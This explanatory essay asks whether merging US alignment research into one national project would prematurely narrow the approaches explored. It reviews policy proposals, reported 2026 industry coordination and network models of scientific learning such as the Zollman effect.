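# Does consolidating alignment research into one project reduce the range of ideas explored?

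## What a single alignment project would bring together

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. AI companies, independent nonprofit groups and universities do this work mostly separately, with their own staff, budgets and computing power. Since 2023, several writers have proposed that the United States bring some or all of it into one national project, usually modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Their reasons are mostly speed, money and security. Consolidating the research might also change how many different ideas the groups try, but the writers discuss this much less.

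The number of ideas matters because nobody yet knows which will work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, finds little scientific consensus on how hard alignment is, and cites the AI company Anthropic's view that the difficulty could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". Researchers have responded with a variety of approaches, each with its own assumptions and methods. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations, and assume that people can learn to read them. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, trains a model to judge its own answers against written principles, and assumes that the principles will still guide it in situations the training never covered.

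Any search among rival approaches involves a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Exploration is trying uncertain options to learn about them, and exploitation is using the option that now looks best. Suppose some neighbours who have always grown the same bean can now try a new one. Depending on the weather, the new bean would outdo the old one in three summers out of four, but the neighbours don't know that. Planting the new bean is exploration and may reduce their harvest, while planting the old one is exploitation. If they judge the new bean on its first summer alone, they have a one in four chance of wrongly preferring the old one. If they grow both for five summers and choose the bean that did better in most of them, that chance falls to about one in ten.

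Dropping the new bean after one bad summer would be premature convergence, which means settling on an inferior approach before anyone has tested the better one enough. The mistake tends to last, because a bean that nobody plants produces no evidence in its favour. The neighbours would do better with transient diversity, in which a community pursues rival approaches long enough to find the best, then converges on it. The convergence matters as much as the diversity, because if the neighbours stayed divided for good, half of them would keep growing the worse bean long after the results showed which was better.

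### Information, allocation and resources

Consolidation can involve sharing information, centralizing allocation and pooling resources, but a plan may do only one of these. Sharing information means that more researchers see each other's results, and see them sooner. Central allocation means that one body decides which approaches receive people, money and computing power. Pooling resources means holding computing power, models, data and staff in common, regardless of who decides how to use them.

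Research teams can share information without sharing management, and they can share management without sharing information. Suppose that ten independent laboratories publish every result, including failures, on the day they get it. They all have access to the same results, but each has its own director and funders, so a director who distrusts the general opinion can keep funding an unpopular approach. Now suppose that one secret government project houses ten teams in separate buildings and forbids them to discuss their work with each other. A single director assigns all the money and staff, and the teams use the same computers, but a discouraging result in one building can't discourage the teams in the others.

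The distinction matters in practice because each kind of merger could narrow research in its own way and could also widen it. Researchers who all see the same early results may all draw the same conclusion from them, but they can also avoid repeating each other's failures. A central body can underfund an approach that it misjudges, or fund work that no company would. Pooled computing power lets a small team run experiments it could not run alone, although methods that do not suit the shared equipment may lose out. Anyone worried about premature convergence therefore has to ask which of the three a given plan would merge, and how far.

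### Proposals for a national project

Samuel Hammond made an early and detailed case for a project devoted to safety. He called for one in Politico in May 2023 and set out its functions a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The project would bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols. It would speed up construction of government-owned data centres disconnected from outside networks. It would compel the companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models in those secure facilities. Outside scientists would get testbeds for studying the insides of large models, and government agencies would get a platform for training their own models.

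Hammond's main reason was urgency, since he thought very powerful AI might arrive within years, too soon for the usual procedures of government. But he also argued that a public project would explore a wider range of models. Companies, he wrote, tend to leave large regions of possible AI models "under-explored" because nobody will pay for a training run that has no commercial value. One of his examples was models that sacrifice some performance to be easier to interpret. Another was models deliberately trained to behave badly so that researchers can watch how the failures develop, which he considered too dangerous for a private company to do. A government could afford such experiments. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at no more than $200 million, against $24 billion in today's money for the Manhattan Project.

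Hammond's plan would merge information, allocation and resources to a considerable degree, but with exceptions. Companies could carry on with low-risk work as before. Smaller groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center would have a strong say in the project's priorities, so that it did not crowd out or duplicate their existing work, and the project might distribute money through competitions. The project would also go beyond alignment, because Hammond wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could then justify. He thought this was the only way to learn years in advance what such models can do.

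The proposal with the most official standing concerns building AI in general. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. The programme's stated purpose does not include alignment.

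Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept the case for a very large programme but would model it on Apollo, which put people on the Moon, rather than on the Manhattan Project. Each of those programmes cost about 0.4 percent of US national income a year, the equivalent of $100 billion now. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to one product, whereas Apollo was public and civilian, and its technologies found many uses. Chessen and Martell want the new programme to fund "alternative technical approaches", because private investment goes overwhelmingly to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and China might succeed by another path. They mean approaches to building AGI, and list safety research separately. Still, their plan is a useful counterexample to the assumption that central funding must narrow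 the search. Whether it would broaden the search in practice depends on who distributes the money and how long they are willing to support an approach that is behind.

Of these proposals, Hastings-Woodhouse's report deals most directly with variety in alignment research. She starts from a scenario in which the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development, and takes no position on whether that is likely or desirable. Drawing on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, she proposes safeguards for such a project, including a board that can block the training of new models and a protected channel for staff who dissent. The safety and alignment division would have one sub-team for each research agenda the project decides to pursue. This is meant to keep research directions diverse, since it is unclear which of them, if any, will yield results. The sub-teams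 would meet regularly to compare findings, and could merge to pursue a single direction if it looked particularly promising.

Groups like these, which pursue rival approaches or work independently on the same question within one project, are parallel teams. Hastings-Woodhouse's version is in effect a plan for transient diversity. Its weak point is that the teams share results regularly and answer to the same leadership, so everyone would learn of one agenda's early successes at once and have the option of merging. Her recommendation sets no minimum period of separate work, gives no test of what counts as promising, and doesn't provide for agendas that the project has decided not to pursue.

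The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more modest plan. It would enlarge the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small body in the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced models. CAISI had about $10 million a year in mid-2025. The enlarged centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would test models for dangerous capabilities, advise the president in emergencies, and conduct and fund research on alignment, security and control (ways of keeping AI systems in check even if their aims are bad). The paper argues that companies' own reports cannot replace independent assessment and that the government lacks the people and equipment to provide it.

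This proposal concerns alignment and safety, and it would leave the companies' research where it is. The centre would be one more funder, with its own preferences about approaches but no power over anyone else's. Its pooled computing power would also be small. The proposal cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one model, Llama 3.1. Of all these plans, this one is the least able to narrow the field, and for the same reason it could do little to redirect it.

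### What Forethought concluded about a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), presented as a rough research note, tries at greater length to work out whether consolidation would be good. It covers AGI development as a whole and compares one project with several on racing, concentration of power, and information security.

A single project would have no Western competitors, so it would be under less pressure to cut corners to beat them. But China might respond by speeding up, and the authors cannot tell whether racing between the two countries would rise or fall. The effect on security is also uncertain. One project would be easier to protect than several and would probably get the government's best defences, but it would also be a more tempting target. The authors are more confident about the effect on power. A lone project would hold more power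 than any one of several competitors and work more closely with the government, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing. Its founders could build in checks and balances, but the project might later abandon them because its survival would not depend on keeping them.

Forethought concludes that the effect is "very unclear", and its best guess is that consolidation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. It lists what might change its view, such as evidence that only a single project could keep its models safe from theft, or that regulation cannot restrain racing between companies. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

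Lost innovation gets two brief mentions in the analysis. One is the point, in a list of things that might slow the United States down relative to China, that having fewer projects could reduce innovation. The other is the suggestion, in an appendix on whether consolidation is inevitable, that competition might increase innovation by enough to repay the cost of running several projects. In both places, innovation means the pace or efficiency of building AI. The analysis does not consider whether one project would try fewer approaches to alignment or drop a good one too soon.

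A few of its other points bear on that possibility. Competing companies have an incentive to publish safety research, which makes them look more responsible than their rivals, and to scrutinise each other's systems. A merger would weaken both incentives. But the authors expect that teams inside a single project might still race each other, so some rivalry could survive. It is unclear how much of that rivalry would be between different ideas and how much would be a race to carry out the same idea first.

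### Cooperation in late 2026

In 2026 the companies began to coordinate without a national project. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane saw no need for a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts coordination between competitors, but Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a narrow exemption. It would let AI companies exchange information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It would not cover allocating work or pooling resources.

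The talks grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in July for an American body to test the most powerful systems before release. The proposed body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also reports an objection from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, who accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them.

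The planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is expected to set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents, and qualifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The White House then told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, 李 reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Members of the working group had not yet decided whether the authority would run tests itself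 or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

None of those duties involves joint alignment research. A common test could steer research indirectly, because laboratories have a reason to prefer methods that help them pass it, but each company would still choose and fund its own approaches.

Later federal steps have also been about oversight. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment centred on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new rules, according to Stan (2026)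 in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by early December six companies had until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

Congress has three substantial AI bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. The strictest would also place government evaluators inside the companies. Such a regulator could gather a good deal of information from the laboratories without deciding what they research. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) repeats the case Scott made at a policy summit in Ottawa on 24 November for a larger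 response to AI risk, on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

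## How sharing every result can end a search too early

Economists and philosophers have built models in which researchers sometimes do worse when they can see all of each other's results. If a good approach has bad luck and everyone hears of it at once, they may all drop the approach, leaving nobody to find out that it was good. This argument is only about shared information. The researchers in these models have no director or common budget, and each decides what to work on.

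### A choice in which only trying teaches

The models start from the bandit problem, in which a person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns about an option only by trying it. In *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), Bala and Goyal studied what happens when many people face the same bandit problem and can watch some of the others. An earlier version, *Learning from Neighbors* (1996), contains the simplest case.

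Suppose there are two methods, an old one and a new one. Everybody knows that the old method succeeds half the time. The new method succeeds either 60 percent or 40 percent of the time, and nobody knows which. Using the old method can't settle the question, because it succeeds half the time in either case.

Each person starts with some probability that the new method is better, and uses it if that probability is above one half. After every round people revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a belief to new evidence. The rule is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability that the new method is better divided by the probability that it is worse:

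revised odds = earlier odds × (chance of this result if the new method is better ÷ chance of this result if it is worse)

Each success with the new method multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, so one success cancels one failure.

The people in the model always use the method that currently looks better and never try the other one just to learn about it. Bala and Goyal assumed this partly to keep the mathematics manageable, but real groups have a reason to behave similarly. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes exploration as a kind of public good. Whoever tries a doubtful option bears the risk, while everyone who sees the result benefits, so individuals left to themselves may explore too little.

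Suppose researchers always use whichever method currently looks better. If everyone's probability that the new method is better falls below one half, they all return to the old method permanently, because nobody is gathering evidence about the new one that could change their minds. If they instead adopt a new method that is worse, they keep getting evidence against it and eventually stop.

Bala and Goyal showed that more links between people can make the trap more dangerous. In their example, each person in an infinite line sees the results of the neighbour on either side. Everyone also sees the results of the same five people, called the Royal Family. Everyone starts mildly in favour of the new method, giving it a probability of being better between 0.5 and about 0.69 with the success rates above. The new method is in fact better, and infinitely many people try it in the first round.

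All five royals fail with a probability of about 1 percent (0.4 multiplied by itself five times). Anyone who sees those five failures sees at most three successes, their own and their two neighbours'. Failures then outnumber successes by at least two, which is enough to lower even the most hopeful person's confidence in the new method below one half. Everyone abandons the method after a single round, although the whole society's combined results would show overwhelmingly that it works.

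Without the Royal Family, the same society is certain to settle on the better method eventually. People far apart on the line see separate sets of results, and each has some chance of never seeing a run of failures bad enough to put them off the better method. Because the line is endless, this will happen to somebody. Their neighbours see the successes and adopt the method, and it spreads.

### Four researchers and two unlucky results

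Real research communities are finite, so all their members can get misleading results at once. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman asked whether extra links between scientists would still do harm in small groups. The paper opens with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who must choose between an established treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 respectively, so C and D test it while A and B continue with the established one.

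Suppose the new treatment is better, but both experiments come out slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two-thirds. D, the most hopeful of the four, starts with odds of 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. The two results reduce these to about 0.86, a probability of 0.46. The other three end up lower still, so all four now prefer the established treatment and will never return to the new one. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

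Zollman points out that D would have continued if D had not heard about C's result. If A and C worked in one laboratory and B and D in another, and the laboratories did not share results, each laboratory would see one unlucky result instead of two.

| Researcher | Probability at the start | After both results, shared by all | After only their own laboratory's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
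| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

D stays above one half, at about 0.564 (Zollman's paper gives 0.5621, apparently a slip), and tests the new treatment again. If the researchers continue this way for a second round, the chance that all four have abandoned the better treatment by the end of it is about 25 percent when they share everything and about 6 percent when the laboratories keep apart.

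But the separation also stops each laboratory from learning of the other's good results. C only slightly favoured the new treatment at first, so A and C's laboratory gives up on it whenever C's first result is bad, which happens 40 percent of the time. If the laboratories shared results, a good result from D could cancel C's bad one and keep C working on the treatment. And if D goes on to show that the treatment works, A and C never find out. Keeping the laboratories apart makes it more likely that somebody persists with the better treatment but reduces the chance that everybody ends up using it. The researchers would have to start sharing results at some point to get both benefits.

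### Cycles, wheels and complete networks

Zollman then ran computer simulations of groups that were all connected, but to different degrees. The new method was always better. Each simulated researcher started with a random probability between 0 and 1 that the new method was better, used whichever method looked better, and updated on their own results and those of the researchers they were linked to. A run ended in failure when everyone had gone back to the old method, or in success when everyone was more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one was better.

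Zollman compared three patterns of links, with 10,000 runs for each pattern at each group size. In the cycle, the researchers form a ring and see only the results of the two people beside them. The wheel is a ring with one person who is linked to everyone. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. At every group size he tried, the cycle found the better method most often and the complete network least often, with the wheel in between. A less connected community can be more likely to reach the right answer, though more slowly, and this finding is now called the Zollman effect.

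Zollman's results are evidence that the danger does not come from a few people having too much influence, though the Royal Family example might suggest it does. The complete network did worse than the wheel, even though all its members have the same number of links and nobody is at the centre. To test this more thoroughly, he simulated every possible network of three to six researchers, again 10,000 times each.

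Among the six-person networks, denser networks succeeded less often. Density, the share of possible communication links that exist, was the best predictor of success. (A ten-person cycle has 10 of its 45 possible links, a density of 22 percent, while a complete network has a density of 100 percent.) The only other measure that improved the prediction much was the extent to which a researcher's contacts were also linked to each other, which was also associated with failure. How unequally the links were distributed had no correlation with success. Making a research project's teams equal would therefore not be enough to avoid the problem if every team still saw every result immediately.

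Zollman also compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one, which was sparser, to see how dense networks failed. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed methods in the complete network. When only one person was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it a round later. Its members had seen much the same evidence, and their probabilities were closer to one half, so a single bad result could change which method they favored. In the sparser network, a run of unlucky results affected only the people nearby, and others kept working on the new method long enough to get better results.

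The improvement in reliability was moderate and took a lot of time. All the six-person networks succeeded in 80 to 90 percent of runs, but the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Zollman warns that the exact percentages depend on how far apart the two methods are, so only the ordering of the networks means much. The difference in speed increased with network size, as complete networks became faster because each round brought everyone more results, while cycles and wheels became slower.

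Whether the extra reliability is worth the time depends on the problem. Zollman would limit information sharing when getting the right answer matters more than getting it soon, as long as all the researchers stay connected at least indirectly. He would prefer a dense network when speed matters most, or when the researchers' first estimates are probably close to the truth. These considerations conflict in alignment research. Samuel Hammond's case for a national project rests on urgency, which favours sharing, but a wrong answer about how to control a very powerful system could be hard to undo.

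The simulations also cover only the cases in which the new method is better. When the old method is better, every connected group ends up using it, and the group's density affects only how quickly. In a field where most new ideas are worse than the old ones, premature convergence would therefore be a risk only for the few that are better, though those few may be the ones that matter.

### Sharing conclusions without the evidence

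A group can also settle too early because its members share too little. In what economists call an information cascade, people see what others have decided but not why. Zollman gives the example of a bag of mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red".

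The first of them must have drawn at least two reds. Combined with your draw, that makes either three of each colour or four reds and two blues, so red is already the better guess. You say "red" too, and your blue marbles don't affect anyone else's guess. The people after you reason the same way, so the whole line can guess wrong even if all their marbles, counted together, would have given the right answer.

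People would break the cascade if they showed each other their marbles, so more sharing helps in this model, while in Zollman's it can hurt. A consolidated project could run into either problem. If its teams heard each other's verdicts on an approach but secrecy kept them from seeing the data, they would be at risk of a cascade, and sharing the data would help. If they all saw the same data from the start, they would be closer to Zollman's complete network.

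### Keeping someone on the unpopular approach

In the bandit models, the harm comes from combining full sharing with a rule that everyone uses whatever looks best. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers on a product review website who arrive one after another, read the full history, and choose between two products of unknown quality. The paper proves that if every customer chooses the product that looks best, there is some chance that nearly everyone ends up with the worse one, and that this chance does not fall to zero as the number of customers grows.

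The expected loss from bad choices therefore rises in proportion to the number of customers. The best algorithms for such problems see the same history but deliberately try options that have had little testing. Their losses grow only with the logarithm of the number of choices made, so going from a thousand choices to a million would roughly double the losses rather than multiply them by a thousand. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) notes that failures among short-sighted customers remain substantially likely even when the group begins with many samples of each option.

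A small number of optimists can do much of the exploring that the algorithm would do. Banihashem and colleagues define optimists as people who judge each option by the top of the range that the evidence allows. An option with few trials has a wide range, so optimists find it attractive and test it. Even a small fraction of optimists among the customers greatly reduces the group's losses, because everyone else sees their results. Pessimists do not help, even if their pessimism is mild.

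Researchers in a national project could share every result and still avoid ending the search too early if the director kept some of them on approaches that currently looked worse. Nobody could give that order to ten independent laboratories that publish everything, although one of them might persist with such an approach out of conviction. Central allocation could therefore offset this drawback of sharing results, but only if the director is willing to fund work that the evidence so far counts against.

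Firmly held opinions can have the same effect without a director. In 2010 Zollman published a second version of the model, in which both methods had unknown success rates and the researchers differed in how firmly they held their first opinions. The model treats the firmness of an opinion as an imaginary record of past trials. A researcher who starts with a record of 4 successes and 4 failures, and then sees 8 successes in 12 trials, raises their estimate of the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6. A researcher who starts with 44 successes and 44 failures raises it only to 0.52 after the same 12 trials.

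The two methods were almost equally good, with success rates of 50 and 49.9 percent. When the researchers held their first opinions loosely, the results matched those of 2007, and the cycle did better than the complete network. When Zollman made the opinions very firm, in groups of seven, the complete network did best. Its members no longer dropped a method after a few bad results, so sharing those results could not make the whole group abandon it too early. Their combined evidence was also enough to convince everyone eventually.

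The firm believers in the cycle did badly because each saw too few results to overcome such strong opinions. Many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure. Limited information and stubbornness each preserve diversity for a while, but together they preserve it for too long, which is why he described the goal as transient diversity. By the same reasoning, a project that shares everything needs some researchers who are slow to give up. If a project keeps its teams apart, its researchers must still be open to persuasion when the results eventually reach them.

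Gabriel and O'Connor (2024), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, found that moderate confirmation bias (the tendency to dismiss evidence against what one already believes) often helped simulated groups of researchers, because biased researchers kept testing a method that others would have dropped too soon. But when the bias was so strong that researchers ignored all evidence for the method they did not favour, the group could split into camps that never agreed.

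### The case of stomach ulcers

Zollman's 2010 paper illustrates the danger with the history of peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed them mainly on stomach acid. Some earlier researchers had suspected bacteria, but in 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined stomach tissue from more than a thousand people and found none. According to the usual account, his study led researchers to abandon the bacterial explanation for about thirty years. But Palmer had used a stain that does not show these bacteria well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later identified the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* as the main cause of ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

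On this account, nobody behaved badly. Palmer's study looked careful, and doctors who read it had good reason to work on acid instead. Zollman suggested that doctors might have accepted the bacterial explanation sooner if fewer people had read the study, or if more of its readers had been too stubborn to believe it. He added that the two together would have been just as bad, because doctors who were both uninformed and dogmatic might still disagree today.

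Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, found that the field had largely given up on the bacterial explanation before Palmer published. They searched English-language articles on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Of the 162 papers they analysed, four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. Words related to acid appeared in 145.

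They offer several other explanations for the decline. Researchers had named the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. An operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion seemed to work as a treatment. Many doctors had also come to believe that stress and personality caused ulcers, especially after the disease spread among soldiers in the Second World War. The search does not cover papers in other languages, and it cannot show what would have happened without Palmer. But it undermines the best-known historical example of the Zollman effect.

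Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement will be easy to find. They argue that when some scientists wrongly reject a hypothesis, others usually keep defending it, so the result is a controversy instead of general abandonment. Sharing a flawed study widely also gives more people a chance to notice the flaw. An earlier paper that Palmer cited had warned that his kind of stain was unsuitable. The researchers in Zollman's simulations cannot use such a warning, because their results can mislead by chance but never because of a faulty method. They therefore gain nothing from checking each other's work.

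## When less communication helps and when it does not

Zollman's simulated researchers faced an unusually hard choice between an old method that succeeded 50 percent of the time and a new one that succeeded 50.1 percent of the time. Each researcher ran 1,000 trials a round. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with clearer differences between the methods, different amounts of data and larger groups. In most of these cases, limiting communication made the groups slower without making them noticeably more reliable.

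### How large the effect is

They compared two of Zollman's networks, the sparse cycle and the fully connected complete network. They varied the new method's success rate from 50.1 to 70 percent, the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000, and the group size from 4 to 100. They ran each combination at least 10,000 times and measured the Zollman effect as the difference between the two networks' success rates.

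With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the effect shrank quickly as the new method improved:

| Success rate of the new method | Chance that one researcher's round of trials makes it look worse | Advantage of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1 percent | 46 percent | about 8 percentage points |
| 51 percent | 25 percent | less than 2 percentage points |
| 52.5 percent | 5 percent | none |

When the methods are almost equally good, even 1,000 trials are barely better than a coin toss at telling them apart, so a whole group can easily get misleading results at the same time. When the better method succeeds 52.5 percent of the time, one researcher's results seldom mislead and the combined results of ten almost never do, so sharing results is safe.

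Smaller batches of data made the effect larger. Researchers need about the same total amount of data to settle on a method, whatever the size of the batches. But when batches are small, researchers reconsider their choice more often, so they have more chances to act on a short run of bad luck.

The effect was smaller in larger groups, because they collect so much data each round that the total is rarely misleading. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12 percent of runs, and the cycle found it in all of them. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977. Limiting communication raised reliability by less than one percentage point and made the search about a hundred times as long.

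Zollman had expected the cycle to be more reliable at any setting. Rosenstock and colleagues never found it to be less reliable, and they allow that it might have a tiny advantage where their simulations could not detect one. The cycle was always clearly slower in their simulations.

### Better ways to avoid settling too early

In an earlier draft, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reducing communication a "robustly poor recommendation". They pointed out that less communication helps only when good data are scarce, which is when researchers most need each other's results. Running larger experiments or adding researchers would make a group just as reliable with much less delay. If neither is possible, some researchers can keep testing the option that looks worse. In the published version, they added that a field can require a minimum amount of evidence before anyone accepts or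 rejects a theory. They also concluded more cautiously that the results should reduce confidence "to some degree" that the Zollman effect is common in real research.

The objection about scarce data applies less to temporary separation, because teams that work apart for two years and then exchange their records lose time but no data. Still, these remedies matter for consolidation, because a merged project might be better able to use them than separate groups. It could pool computing power for larger experiments, and its leaders could refuse to close a line of work until it had been tested fairly.

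Deliberate exploration can reverse the advantage of less communication. Rosenstock and colleagues re-examined a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which eight researchers usually choose the option with the best record but sometimes try the other one. The cycle earned more on average when they tried the other option 5 percent of the time, but the complete network earned more when they tried it 35 percent of the time, because the group kept testing both options and everyone could use the results. Both differences shrank when the better option was clearly better or its results varied less.

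Rosenstock and colleagues do accept the value of transient diversity. In all the models they discuss, a group needs to disagree for a while to avoid rejecting a good theory, even if limiting communication is a poor way to produce that disagreement. A later model of a different kind of search fits this view. In *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025), simulated foragers learn from others within a certain distance. When that distance is short, they form many isolated groups. They search most efficiently at an intermediate distance, where the groups stay different for a while and then come together.

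### Scientists who are cautious, or who argue

In Zollman's model, researchers switch methods as soon as the other one looks even slightly better. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) changed this and several other assumptions and found that the effect of communication depends heavily on the circumstances.

*What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* describes the changes. Two theories start out almost equally successful, but the better one improves as scientists develop it and the worse one declines. Everyone therefore finds the better theory eventually, so Frey and Šešelja measured how long this took in groups of 4 to 11 scientists. In some runs, scientists showed inertia, meaning that they switched only after the rival theory had looked better for ten rounds. In others, they treated the theories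 as equally good unless their estimated success rates differed by more than 10 percentage points. Frey and Šešelja also tested criticism, which helped scientists discover the strengths or weaknesses of their own theory sooner.

The cycle was faster than the complete network when scientists had neither inertia nor a margin within which they treated theories as equal. With either form of caution, the cycle was no faster, and in some cases slower. Criticism alone did not make the complete network as fast as the cycle.

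Frey and Šešelja then looked for runs that resembled the traditional account of stomach ulcer research, in which everyone agreed on the wrong theory for a while, but for less than a third of the run. About 7 percent of the cycle runs fitted this pattern, but only 0.6 percent of the complete network runs did, because fully connected groups seldom stayed divided for so long. They concluded that a lack of caution or criticism was a more likely cause of the mistake than sharing Palmer's study too widely. But they chose these runs using the traditional timeline, which is wrong if doctors had largely lost interest in bacteria before Palmer published, as Radomski and colleagues found.

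Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*, replaced the bandit problem with a model in which a theory is a branching set of arguments that scientists discover gradually. An argument in one theory can attack an argument in another, and scientists who find an attack on their own theory look for an answer to it. They judge each theory by how many of its arguments face no unanswered attack that they know of, and move to a rival if their own falls too far behind. Reading other people's results takes time away from research.

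The scientists worked in teams that shared everything internally. Borg and colleagues varied the chance that a scientist also shared recent findings with other teams, from 0 to 100%. Teams that shared nothing with other teams did worst. If each team worked on a single theory, constant sharing was fastest and about as successful as occasional sharing. If the teams were mixed, any amount of sharing gave similar results, except that the largest groups were faster when they shared constantly.

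Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, gives two reasons for the difference from Zollman's results. First, isolated scientists who know only part of a debate may think a theory is sound because they have never heard the objections to it. Second, work on one theory also uncovers problems in its rivals, whereas in Zollman's model scientists learn about the new method only when someone uses it.

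Borg and colleagues did not directly refute Zollman. They ran each setting only 100 times and called their results preliminary. They also counted a run as successful if no theory had more supporters than the best one, so a community that stayed evenly divided could count as a success, whereas Zollman required everyone to agree.

*Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* later tested the value of diversity itself, using an argument-based model. Diversity was associated with success only under specific conditions. Efficiency depended on how scientists evaluated theories and on the network they belonged to, while caution did not always affect it much. The study concludes that the importance of transient diversity depends heavily on the model. The claim that diversity is valuable is therefore better supported in bandit models than in models where scientists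 can learn about a theory without working on it.

### When diversity becomes lasting division

Stubbornness, confirmation bias and distrust can all keep a group from settling too early, but some carry greater risks than others. Stubborn researchers in Zollman's 2010 model still count every result they see, so enough evidence eventually persuades them. Frey and Šešelja note that if the simulations run for long enough, all the groups of firm believers reach the right answer. Too much stubbornness in this model slows the group down but does not divide it permanently.

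Confirmation bias is riskier because it affects which results count, and a strong bias could permanently divide Gabriel and O'Connor's simulated groups. Distrust can also divide a community permanently, whatever its network looks like. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) describes this result from the pair's earlier model, in which researchers give less weight to evidence from people whose beliefs are very different from their own. Zollman, however, lists ignoring certain subgroups as one way to preserve diversity, since an unlucky result then affects fewer people.

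Suppose one group of researchers uses a better new method and another uses the old one. The second group can learn about the new method only from the first group's results. It will eventually change its mind if it gives those results some weight, but if it distrusts them so much that it ignores them, it has no other evidence to learn from. Meanwhile the first group becomes more confident, so the two groups' beliefs move further apart and the distrust grows.

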